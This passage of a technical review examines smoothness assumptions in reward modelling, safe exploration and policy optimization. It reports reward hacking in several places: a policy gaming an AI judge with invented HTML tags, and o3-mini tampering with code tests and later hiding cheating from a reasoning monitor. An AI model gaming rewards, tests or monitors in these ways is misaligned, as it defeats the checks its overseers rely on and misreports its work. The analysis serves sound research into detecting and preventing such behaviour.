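This caution applies to the math results, for which the researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty. The rule-based reward for GSM8K gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. Without a penalty, the policy prioritized format over accuracy. Gradient regularization shifted the balance back toward correct answers, with slightly worse formatting. But the rules measured both correctly, and the problem was how the developers had weighted them, which does not require a sharp peak in the reward.

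The same is true of MATH, a harder set of problems. Qwen 2.5 1.5B reached 57.6 percent with gradient regularization and 54.8 percent without. On the hardest fifth of question categories, accuracy fell from 15.2 percent at step 250 to 14.3 percent at step 1,000 without regularization, and rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent with it. The paper calls neglecting hard questions a form of reward hacking. But the theorem is about wrong scores, and a policy can neglect hard questions even if the checker grades every answer correctly.

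*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) suggests another reason why flatness could help, one that doesn't involve proxy errors. Kim, Lee and Yoon also sought flat maxima while training on math problems, but their rewards depended on whether an answer was right. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed (15.6 percent without their method, 15.2 with it). The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8 to 67.3 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. They think the gain occurs because their method preserves rare but correct solutions that ordinary training suppresses.

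The experiment with an AI judge fits the sharp-peak theory best. The judge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy learned to get high grades by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Gradient regularization roughly doubled the final accuracy, to 41.0 percent. The same policy model reached 52.1 percent on the rule-based reward with no penalty, which means that many of the judge's errors still did harm.

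A rising gradient norm may be only one sign of a broader change in training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of parameter updates change much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. Restricting the updates to directions taken from a clean run delayed the hacking. Measuring the gradient norm and the update directions in the same runs would show which changes first.

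The experiments are good evidence that gradient regularization is worth trying, especially with weak reward models or judges. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because its premises about the policy are false in every experiment and the method also helped when the errors were not the kind the theorem describes.

### When the true reward really jumps

In mathematics, one wrong digit can lower the true reward from 2 points to 0. If distance is the number of edited tokens and δ is large enough to include such pairs of answers, Lδ must be at least 2. Proposition 3.4 then doesn't apply for any K below 2, because the condition K > Lδ fails.

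Assuming Lδ = 0.5 anyway would lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the proxy is identical to the true reward, and 10 percent of sampled pairs consist of a right answer and a wrong one that differ by one digit. With K just below 2, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.013, but the real excess is zero. Treating sharp peaks as errors in this case means treating the most useful part of the reward as a defect. Ackermann and colleagues concede that one could see the true reward in reasoning tasks as nonzero only for a single answer in a specific format, but they consider it more reasonable to measure distance by meaning.

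Gradient regularization can still work in this case because it penalizes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, not the text. Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the right answer with probability p = σ(θ). Its average reward is 2p, which changes smoothly with θ even though the reward jumps from one answer to the other. The gradient is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and only 0.02 at p = 0.99. The penalty therefore hardly affects a policy that is reliably right.

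The gradient is also 0.02 at p = 0.01, so a low gradient norm indicates that the policy has settled on an answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

### Flat but wrong regions

A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly flat but useless for training. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the training objective is flat when a reward model gives the policy's responses similar scores, even if it ranks them accurately.

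Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor flat but incorrect maxima and could even cause reward hacking there. They did not observe this and know of no proxy with such maxima. A preference for length is a plausible candidate. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every extra word. Similar responses would get similar scores, but a thousand words of padding would raise the score by 10 points. Liu and colleagues also list exaggerated style among the results of reward hacking, and a reward model could favor it just as gradually.

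A LessWrong thread, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, discusses a model rewarded only for brevity, which learned to give very short replies that didn't answer the question. One commenter doubts that reward hacking is generally more sensitive to parameter changes than honest behavior is. But the thread reports far fewer non-answers from an algorithm that averages rewards over randomly altered parameters, so seeking broad maxima may help even in this case.

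Comparing several reward models doesn't reliably expose a broad error either. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies exploited features that all the models in a group wrongly rewarded. A developer who watches only the gradient norm could mistake a flat region of highly rewarded, padded answers for success. To find such an error, someone has to collect new judgments of the policy's current responses.

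## Conservative optimization and safe exploration

When new judgments are too expensive to collect, or a bad trial could do real damage, developers have to act cautiously where they have little data. They can lower the predicted scores of unfamiliar inputs so that optimization doesn't favor them, or they can run only the trials they can prove are safe. The methods in this section do one or the other, and they rely on smoothness to infer something about unmeasured inputs from measured ones.

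### Lowering the scores that an optimizer finds

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies design problems, such as choosing a protein sequence or the shape of a robot, using a fixed dataset of past designs and their measured scores. The usual approach is to train a neural network f̂ to predict the score, then change a design step by step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest (gradient ascent). The network is a proxy reward, and gradient ascent soon reaches designs whose scores the network overestimates.

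Conservative objective models look for these designs during training. The algorithm repeatedly takes a design from the data, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network, and includes the result in the loss:

minimize ½ · E_data[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α · (E_found[f̂(x)] − E_data[f̂(x)])

The first term fits the measured scores y. The second lowers the predictions on designs that ascent found and raises those on the data, because lowering alone would make the network underrate familiar designs too. The weight α sets the degree of caution. In practice, the algorithm adjusted α until the average prediction on found designs exceeded the average on the data by no more than a fixed amount. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

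If the network could set every prediction independently, this loss would raise each prediction on the data to y + α and lower those on found designs without limit. But the network has a Lipschitz constant, L̂, so its prediction at distance d from a design x in the data can't be lower than f̂(x) − L̂ · d.

### What the lower bound requires

Proposition 1 of the paper states that, if α is large enough, the average prediction on found designs is no higher than their average true score. The network can still overrate individual designs. For example, if two found designs have true scores of 0 and 1 and predictions of −2 and 2, the proposition holds, but the network overrates the second design by 1, and an optimizer would choose that design.

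The proposition has several premises:

- The true score is L-Lipschitz.
- The network is Lipschitz with a constant L̂ "sufficiently larger" than L.
- The network follows neural tangent kernel theory, an idealized account of extremely wide networks in which each small training step changes the predictions almost linearly.
- The weight α is "sufficiently large", with no formula for how large.

The second premise is needed because the prediction must be able to fall at least as far as the true score, which may fall steeply. Suppose a design in the data has a score and a prediction of 0.8, and ascent moves 0.5 away from it. With L = 1, the true score at the new design is at least 0.3. A network with L̂ = 2 can lower its prediction to −0.2, which is low enough. With L = 20, the true score could be −9.2, so even the network's lowest prediction could overrate the design by 9 points. Raising L̂ to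 40 lets the prediction fall to −19.2, which makes a valid lower bound possible again, but a bound this low gives almost no information about the design. If the true score is discontinuous, no finite L̂ is enough.

A large L̂ also weakens the guarantee for the design that the final search selects. The proposition covers the designs found during training, and the paper extends it to the final design by adding an offset that depends on L̂ and the distance between the final design and those found during training. With L̂ = 40 and a distance of 0.1, the prediction for the final design can be 4 points higher than the prediction that training lowered.

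The third premise also has a problem. The proof relies on an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning to show that the penalty lowers the average prediction on found designs, but this doesn't hold for every model that meets the stated conditions. One counterexample is f̂(x) = θx with θ = −1, where x = 2 is the only design in the data. Ascent moves toward smaller x, say to x = 1. The penalty is then α · (θ − 2θ) = −αθ, so training raises θ, and the prediction at x = 1 rises with it.

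The method nevertheless did well in experiments on seven design tasks. Each algorithm produced 128 designs, and the researchers scored the best of them. Conservative models reached a normalized average of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method, plain gradient ascent on the average of several networks. Results from ascent on a single ordinary network peaked and then got worse with further steps, while the conservative version stayed stable.

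The median of the 128 designs shows a smaller advantage, 0.590 compared with 0.574 for the best alternative. In one task, where each design was a set of 5,126 weights for a network that controls a hopping robot, the median design scored 0.375, far below the 1.0 of the best design in the data. A low median may not matter to a laboratory that can test 128 proteins and keep the best one, but it matters more to a developer who has to use a design untested.

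Trabucco and colleagues argue that when the true score is not smooth, making a network smoother may not help, but conservative predictions still might. This is plausible, but their proposition doesn't apply to that case. Other forms of pessimism replace the Lipschitz assumption with an assumption about coverage.

### Errors in a learned simulator

Sparse data also make it hard to predict what an action will do. An agent can plan with a learned simulator, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Asadi and colleagues measure the simulator's error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

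Suppose an object starts at a known position and the real environment moves it by 1.00 to the left or right at random, while the simulator moves it by 1.01. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of outcomes is 0.01, which matches the intuition that the simulator is nearly right. But two other common measures, total variation distance and KL divergence, take their maximum values of 1 and infinity because the possible outcomes don't overlap.

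But 0.01 is a distance between states, and a developer wants to know the error in reward. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality theorem states that the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. So if the reward has a Lipschitz constant of K_R, its averages differ by at most K_R times the distance. Suppose the reward falls by 100 points within 0.01 of the edge of a cliff. Then K_R is at least 10,000, and a simulator error of 0.01 may change the expected reward by 100. If the reward jumps, the Wasserstein distance gives no bound. A total variation bound only requires the reward to have a limited range, but in the example it would allow an error as large as that range.

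Errors also build up over several steps. Let Δ be the largest one-step error in any state and for any action. Each step adds up to Δ of new error and multiplies the existing error by up to K, so after n steps the total is at most

Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Here K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the simulator and the real environment. With Δ = 0.01, the bound after 20 steps is 0.09 for K = 0.9, 0.2 for K = 1, 0.57 for K = 1.1 and about 10,500 for K = 2. Asadi and colleagues calculate K = 2 even for a simple grid with obstacles.

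For the value function, with the actions fixed and future rewards discounted by γ, the error is at most

γ · K_R · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), provided that K < 1/γ

With γ = 0.9, K_R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this gives 0.9 for K = 1 and 9 for K = 1.1. From K = 1.12 on there is no bound. (The loss of smoothness over long horizons also affects value functions when the simulator is perfect.)

Because K is the smaller of two constants, a developer can keep it small by building a smooth simulator, without knowing how smooth the environment is. However, this can increase Δ. For example, two starting positions for a ball on a ridge might be 0.01 apart but lead to resting places 10 apart. A simulator with K = 1 must predict resting places within 0.01 of each other, so at least one prediction is wrong by almost 5. Changing the simulator doesn't affect K_R, which is a property of the reward.

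*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on agents that must stay safe while they learn, avoids a purely Lipschitz analysis because the number of samples needed would grow exponentially with the planning horizon. It instead assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm, a measure of roughness that is central to the literature on safe exploration.

### Certifying an untried point

In safe exploration, every trial has to be safe, including those made while the algorithm is still learning. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Researchers have used versions of it to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. Each input x, such as a controller setting, has an unknown score f(x) that must not fall below a threshold h. SafeOpt proceeds as follows:

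1. It starts from at least one input that is known to be safe.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every input a predicted score and an uncertainty σ. The prediction minus β · σ serves as a lower bound ℓ on the true score.
3. It certifies an untried input x′ if some certified input x satisfies ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
4. Among the certified inputs that might be the best, or might allow it to certify new ones, it tries the one with the most uncertain score and returns to step 2.

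Suppose a tested setting has a measured margin of 1.0 above the threshold, with no measurement error. If an engineer assumes L = 2, meaning the margin falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, SafeOpt certifies every setting within a radius of 0.5. If the true L is 5, the margin at a distance of 0.5 may be as low as 1.0 − 5 · 0.5 = −1.5, and only settings within 0.2 are guaranteed to be safe.

Assuming too large a constant causes no accidents but slows exploration. With an assumed L of 20, the radius shrinks to 0.05. With six settings to tune, the certified region is a million times smaller by volume than with L = 2.

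This rule cannot certify any new text under edit distance, because pairs like the two mushroom sentences raise L to 2. With a threshold of 0, even a response with the top score of 1 then has a certified radius of only half a token, and no other text is that close.

### The RKHS norm

SafeOpt's guarantee also requires that ℓ really lies below the true score everywhere, which depends on β. The formula for β contains the RKHS norm of the unknown function. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, is a collection of functions built from a kernel k(x, x′), a formula that describes how closely related the scores of two inputs should be. With common kernels, one can picture each function as a sum of smooth bumps of various heights, centered at different inputs. The norm is large if the function is tall or changes quickly. For a function with bump weights a₁, a₂ and so on, centered at x₁, x₂ and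 so on,

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · aⱼ · k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A bound B on this norm implies a Lipschitz condition, because

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · d_k(x, x′), where d_k(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

Suppose k is 1 for identical inputs and 0.9 for two particular inputs. Those two inputs are then about 0.45 apart in the kernel's distance, and a function whose scores for them differ by 2 must have a norm of at least about 4.5. If k is 0.999, the same difference requires a norm of at least about 45. If the kernel is continuous, a function with a jump has no finite norm.

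The norm determines how wide the uncertainty band around the prediction has to be. Without measurement noise, the prediction error at any input is at most B times a number that depends only on the kernel and the measurement locations. If B is half the true norm, the band can be half as wide as it should be, and SafeOpt may certify unsafe inputs as safe.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of set this width by a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, 3 or 4, instead of the formula, which voids the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes a similar criticism of most algorithms in the field. Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drawing 10,000 datasets from each. With β = 2, the true function left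 the band at one or more points in 27 percent of the datasets on average, with large differences between functions.

Newer formulas make β easy to compute if B is known, but the researchers conclude that there is currently no practical way to get a usable bound on the norm. Mathematicians have found many equivalent expressions for the norm, but the researchers know of none that turns what an engineer would realistically know into a numerical upper bound. Measurements don't provide one either. The simplest function that fits them gives only a lower bound, because the true function may have another bump where nobody has measured.

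Their experiments show what happens when the assumed bound is wrong. The true norm was again 10, and the target was for at most 1 percent of runs to include an unsafe trial. The table gives percentages of runs, based on 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions.

| Method | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 |
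| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.859 | 13.38 | 3.16 |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40 |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34 |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, SafeOpt met the 1 percent target on average but missed it by a factor of 13 on one function. An engineer has only one function to optimize, so a good average over many functions is of limited use. Choosing a very large bound on the norm for safety often prevents exploration altogether. It is also unclear what counts as very large, because engineers can't relate the norm to their machine.

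### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

The method in the last row of the table, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety rule. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After measuring a value y at x, it certifies every x′ that satisfies

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is that the true score at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L · d(x, x′). In the earlier example, with a measured margin of 1.0, L = 2 and E = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.45. The guarantee is deterministic, so no trial is unsafe if the premises hold.

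LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified input to try next, but a poor choice of β can now only waste trials. The same argument works under a Hölder condition with known constants. LoSBO comes with no proof that it will find the best reachable input. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can get stuck in unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

The zeros in the table come from runs in which the researchers set L by evaluating the true function on a fine grid, finding its steepest slope and adding 10 percent. This method doesn't work for an unknown function, especially when some of the evaluations would be unsafe. The experiment confirms the proof's result that the rule works with a correct L, and it also shows that the rule explores well.

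Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the Lipschitz constant L and the noise limit are both unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues themselves say that estimating L from data is unsuitable here, because the measurements would already have to be safe. They favor L because it has a clear meaning, the fastest rate at which the score can change, which engineers can often connect to what they know about a machine.

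That is an advantage when such knowledge exists. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have applied a Lipschitz-based algorithm to the steering control of cars, but adds that finding an upper limit on L "is not trivial". It is hard to see what similar knowledge could help us limit L when the reward is human approval and the input is the wording of a response, so the objection is convincing for rewards of that kind.

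### Estimating the bound from data

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm during the search instead of assuming it. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise, and vary freely elsewhere. It computes and sorts their norms, then sets B to a value near the high end. A neural network also estimates the norm, and this estimate can raise B but not lower it. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound gets tighter.

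The theorem guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − κ, that the estimate B is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least 1 − γ. The uncertainty band has its own failure probability δ, so the probability that every trial is safe is at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The experiments used κ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives 0.9 · 0.99 = 89.1 percent. The theorem therefore allows an unsafe trial in up to about 11 percent of runs, a high rate for a machine that can break or hurt someone. Lowering γ strengthens the guarantee but increases the estimate.

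The main remaining premise is that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. But there is only one true function, and nobody knows what distribution it came from. The engineers choose how to generate the random functions, and if the true function is rougher than these tend to be, the estimate may be too low. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to placing a prior on the unknown function. The resulting guarantee is an average over functions, so the failure rate on a particular function can still be high, as SafeOpt's 13.38 percent failure rate on one function shows.

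An earlier version, described in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), takes the average norm of the random functions and adds a margin for sampling error. It assumes that the average over infinitely many random functions is at least as large as the true norm. The 2025 method gives tighter estimates and adds a safety proof for the whole algorithm.

In a test with 200 artificial functions, the 2025 method underestimated the norm twice, well within its guarantee. But the test functions were random sums of bumps, so they suited the method's premise. The researchers also adjusted the controllers of six simulated robots after changing the conditions, for instance by adding wind to a lunar landing. Their method had no unsafe trials and improved all six, while SafeOpt often failed with a small assumed norm and mostly explored too little with a large one. On a real rotating pendulum, all 30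 rounds were safe. This result is encouraging but is weak evidence about rare failures, because if each round independently had a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, all 30 would still be safe about 21 percent of the time.

Tokmak and colleagues also expect smoothness to fail mainly in unsafe regions, which matters for all these methods. In their example, a system multiplies its distance from a resting point by a factor a at every time step. With a = 0.9999 it slowly returns to rest, and with a = 1.0001 it moves away without limit, so a change of 0.0002 in one setting separates success from failure. Their algorithm therefore estimates separate norms for small cubes around the measured points, which lets it explore faster where the function changes gradually. But the premise about random functions must then hold within each cube, and cubes at the edge of the safe region may extend into unmeasured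 areas, where the function may suddenly become steep.

Members of the two groups have since worked together. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) agree that the norm is usually impossible to obtain in practice and that the common rules of thumb invalidate all safety guarantees. To estimate it, they measure a function on finer and finer grids and fit a simple curve to the norms of the functions that interpolate the measurements. Theory gives the rate at which these norms approach the true one, so they can extend the curve to its limit.

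The estimates are very accurate. For sin(2πx) and one choice of kernel, the estimated upper limit was 65.03 and the true norm 64.69. With another kernel, the estimated limit was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. But the method needs noise-free measurements, safe access to the whole input space and a dense grid, with up to 513 points in the one-dimensional tests and 6,561 in the two-dimensional ones. It therefore suits engineers who want to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation, because they can query the slow one freely, but it doesn't help an algorithm that has to establish safety before it measures.

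Many new guarantees still assume a known bound on the norm. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) assumes one for every agent and every round, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes one for every component of the dynamics.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) drops both constants. Its algorithm samples many complete functions that fit the data and uses the highest and lowest sampled values at each input as the limits of the uncertainty band. The sampled functions may contain jumps, so the method doesn't require the true function to be smooth. In 20 rounds on a real pendulum, it had no unsafe trials.

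The guarantee again depends on where the true function comes from. It must be an independent draw from the same distribution as the samples, and the engineers have to specify that distribution. If the real score has a cliff in an untested region and the sampled functions almost never do, the band may miss the cliff, and the algorithm may certify a setting on the wrong side of it.

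## From reward to long-run value and chosen behavior

Many AI tasks are scored by the total reward collected over many steps. The smoothness of this total depends on the reward and on how the environment and the policy respond to small changes, so even a smooth reward can lead to a value function with no finite Lipschitz constant. When the policy with the highest value is chosen, a tiny change in the reward can also switch the choice to a completely different policy.

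### The constant of a value function

Suppose an environment moves from state s to state f(s), with the policy's choices built into f, and pays a reward r(s) at each step. The reward has a Lipschitz constant L_r and the dynamics f have a constant L_f. Two states that start a distance d apart are at most L_f^t · d apart after t steps, so their rewards at that step differ by at most L_r · L_f^t · d. Discounting each step by γ and adding up all the steps gives

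L_r · d · (1 + γL_f + (γL_f)² + …) = L_r · d / (1 − γL_f)

The value function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1 − γL_f) if γL_f is below 1; otherwise the sum is infinite. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100·L_r for L_f = 1, about 198·L_r for L_f = 1.005 and 10,000·L_r for L_f = 1.01. For L_f = 1.02, γL_f exceeds 1, so the formula gives no bound. An engineer who estimates L_f as 1.005 when it is actually 1.01 would get a bound about 50 times too small.

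*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control and Markov Decision* (2024) derives the same limit for the best achievable value by looking ahead one step at a time. If the constant for i steps is L_i, the constant for i + 1 steps is at most L_r + γL_f · L_i. This version also covers tasks that end. With L_f = 1.02, the constant is about 169 times L_r after 100 steps and 1.75 million times L_r after 1,000. A time limit therefore keeps the constant finite, but it may be too large to be useful.

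*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* separates the policy's effect from the environment's by replacing L_f with L_s + L_π · L_a. Here L_s and L_a describe how strongly the next state responds to the current state and to the action, and L_π describes how strongly the policy responds to the state. For example, if L_s = 0.9, L_a = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the sum is 1.0 when L_π = 0.2, which is below the limit of 1/γ ≈ 1.01, but rises above it to 1.05 when L_π = 0.3. The same environment can therefore have a smooth value function under a less reactive policy and a rough one under a more reactive policy.

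This condition is very demanding for a language model. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Appending the same token to two texts doesn't increase their edit distance, and appending different tokens adds at most 1, so L_s = L_a = 1. With γ = 0.99, L_π must be below about 0.01, so changing one token can shift at most about one percentage point of probability between possible next tokens. But changing "2 + 2 =" to "2 + 3 =" should shift nearly all the probability from "4" to "5".

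The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes an environment where states and actions are numbers from 0 to 1 and the goal is to reach state 1. The agent jumps to 1 if its action is larger than the state and to 0 if it is smaller. A tiny change in the state can reverse the outcome, but an agent that always plays 1 reaches the goal from anywhere, so the best achievable value is the same in every state. Some problems also have a structure that preserves smoothness. According to *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026), one such case is an agent that sees only part of the environment's state and whose reward depends smoothly on its beliefs about the rest. Without such a structure, authors usually assume the condition, as *DeepMDP*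 (2019) does for its learned models.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested the effect of smoothing only the reward. They trained simulated robots to imitate an expert with a learned reward, reusing old experience to save data. The robots performed almost as well as the expert when training penalized steepness in the reward, but learned almost nothing without this penalty. The penalty was unnecessary when training used only fresh experience, and in two environments the robots learned faster without it.

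These results support smoothing a learned reward, but they don't show that the value function becomes smooth. Blondé and colleagues warn of "compounding variations", in which steep dynamics or a steep policy make the upper bound on the value function's slope grow very large even though the reward is smooth. Their formula for that bound is also too low. If the state never changes and the reward equals the state, the formula gives a bound of about 7 at γ = 0.99, but the actual slope is 100. The proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares, which is smaller when all the terms have the same sign.

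### Jagged landscapes

A value function without a finite Lipschitz constant may still be Hölder continuous. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) proves Hölder continuity for a Lipschitz reward and a bounded set of states. When the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, L_f, exceeds 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor, the exponent is ln(1/γ)/ln(L_f). With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.02, the exponent is about 0.51, so the value function may be about as steep as the square root function is near zero.

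They also give an extreme example in which the state x moves to 4x(1 − x), a rule known as the logistic map, and the reward is x itself. For any γ of at least 1/2, the value function has no slope at any point, and its graph is jagged at every magnification. Here L_f = 4, so at γ = 0.99 the guaranteed exponent is only 0.007, and even states a ten-billionth apart may have very different values.

Adding a little random noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable, but the function can still be steep. The gradient formula that Harder and Peitz derive allows slopes of about 160 when γ = 0.8, the noise has standard deviation 0.01, and the reward lies between 0 and 1 with a slope of at most 1.

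Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ, so developers also need to know how smoothly the total reward J(θ) from a fixed starting state changes with them. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, answer this with the Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A tiny initial gap grows roughly like e^(λt). For a deterministic policy, they prove that if λ is greater than −log γ, both the value function and J are Hölder continuous with exponent

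−log γ / λ

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.1, so halving the largest possible change in J requires a parameter step about a thousand times smaller. With γ = 0.9, −log γ is about 0.105, which is above λ, so the value function is Lipschitz.

The theorem guarantees a minimum level of smoothness, but a particular J may be much smoother. For instance, J is constant if every state has the same cost, even when the motion is chaotic. But the exponent can't be improved in general. In one of the paper's examples, each step multiplies the state by θ until it reaches an edge at 1 or −1, and the cost is the distance from zero. A system that starts exactly at zero stays there, so its total cost is zero. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a system that starts a ten-billionth away reaches the edge after about 230 steps, and its total cost is at least 9.8.

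The researchers plotted J for a version of the logistic map in which the policy's parameter θ takes the place of the 4. Between θ = 3.3 and 3.9, J became more jagged as γ increased, and at the highest γ it fluctuated violently even within a very small interval. (The paper says that chaos begins at 3.3, but the usual figure is about 3.57.)

Wang and colleagues estimated the exponent for robots by drawing random parameters around a starting point and measuring how fast the variation in J shrank as the draws moved closer to it. At γ = 0.9, a simulated inverted pendulum had an exponent of about 0.99, so J was nearly Lipschitz. The acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, had an exponent of 0.43. For a hopping robot, J was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8, slightly rough at 0.9, and had no recognizable slope at 0.99, a common setting.

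The plots cover one randomly chosen starting point per robot and add up rewards over only the first 1,000 steps. The paper notes that J is smooth over a finite number of steps if the dynamics are differentiable, so for such robots the plots show extreme steepness rather than a true fractal. A language model's average reward also changes smoothly with its parameters if its responses have limited length. The fractal result therefore doesn't rule out gradient regularization for language models, but it is a serious problem for theorems that assume a β-smooth J in long robot tasks.

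Training often works on such tasks anyway. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, studied PPO, a popular algorithm meant to keep each policy update small. In their runs, standard PPO regularly exceeded its limit on update size, while versions that stayed within the limit did worse. They then trained the basic policy gradient algorithm, which has no such limit, with more steps per round for the network that estimates the value function. On standard simulated robots, it matched or beat PPO. Their explanation is that a small change in the policy can change its true value a great deal, so the network needs extra steps to estimate the new value accurately. Whether or not that explanation is right, the result shows that an algorithm's success is weak evidence for the smoothness assumptions in its theory.

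### Jumps in the best policy

Developers usually care about long-run value because they want to choose the policy that maximizes it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines how the chosen policy depends on the reward function. The input is now a whole reward function, and the distance between two reward functions is the largest difference between the rewards they assign to the same action in the same state.

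The best achievable value changes smoothly with the reward function. If two reward functions differ by at most ε everywhere, any fixed policy's total discounted reward differs by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), and so does the best achievable total. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, regardless of how smooth the reward or the dynamics are.

The best action, by contrast, can change abruptly. When several actions tie for the best value, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only best choice. If the policy had split its probability evenly between m tied actions, (m − 1)/m of the total probability moves to that action at once, which is half for two actions and 90 percent for ten. Xu points out that ties are common in language, where many phrasings are equally good, and even more common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer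 is right.

Suppose two answers have true scores of 1.00 and 0.99, and the policy always gives the one with the higher score. An error of 0.01 in each score can swap the scores, and the policy then always gives the worse answer. Entropy regularization removes this jump by adding a bonus, weighted by α, for spreading probability over many answers. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 0.1, the first answer has a probability of 52.5 percent before the swap and 47.5 percent after it.

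Xu proves that the share of probability that moves is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). In this one-step example (γ = 0), the bound is 0.05, almost exactly the share that actually moves. But with α = 0.001, the first answer's probability falls from 99.995 to 0.005 percent. The change is still mathematically continuous, but the bound is now 5, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1.

A larger α puts more probability on bad answers, and this problem grows with the number of bad answers. If we add 10,000 answers with a score of 0.5 to the example, each is unlikely at α = 0.1, but together they receive about 97 percent of the probability. This is one reason to penalize distance from a reference policy instead, since a good reference policy rarely produces bad answers. The KL penalty has the same smoothing effect, with τ in place of α, and it also breaks ties in favor of answers the reference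 policy is more likely to give. A small τ gives as little protection as a small α.

Xu also tested how sensitive training is to the reward, using a large model based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B that handles text and images. Separate reward models scored safety, human values and general quality. Two runs used the same data and differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, but their results on other safety and values benchmarks differed substantially. A third run kept the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe, and this also changed the results considerably.

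The experiments show sensitivity but don't establish a jump. The paper doesn't report how far apart the two safety reward models were, and without repeated runs under identical conditions, some of the difference could be chance. Two points are also too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The KL penalty's strength was only 0.001 in these runs, so even the one-step bound would be informative only for reward differences below 0.002. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks a systematic quantitative test.

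Xu also reinterprets several published cases. In one, OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests for its code when the grader checked only whether they passed. In a follow-up, developers added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, and the model learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. Xu calls this an abrupt policy shift but concedes that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. A small reward term can be useful. In another case, a model penalized 0.0003 points for each token above or below a requested length learned to control the length of its reasoning without becoming less accurate.

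### Errors everywhere and errors on average

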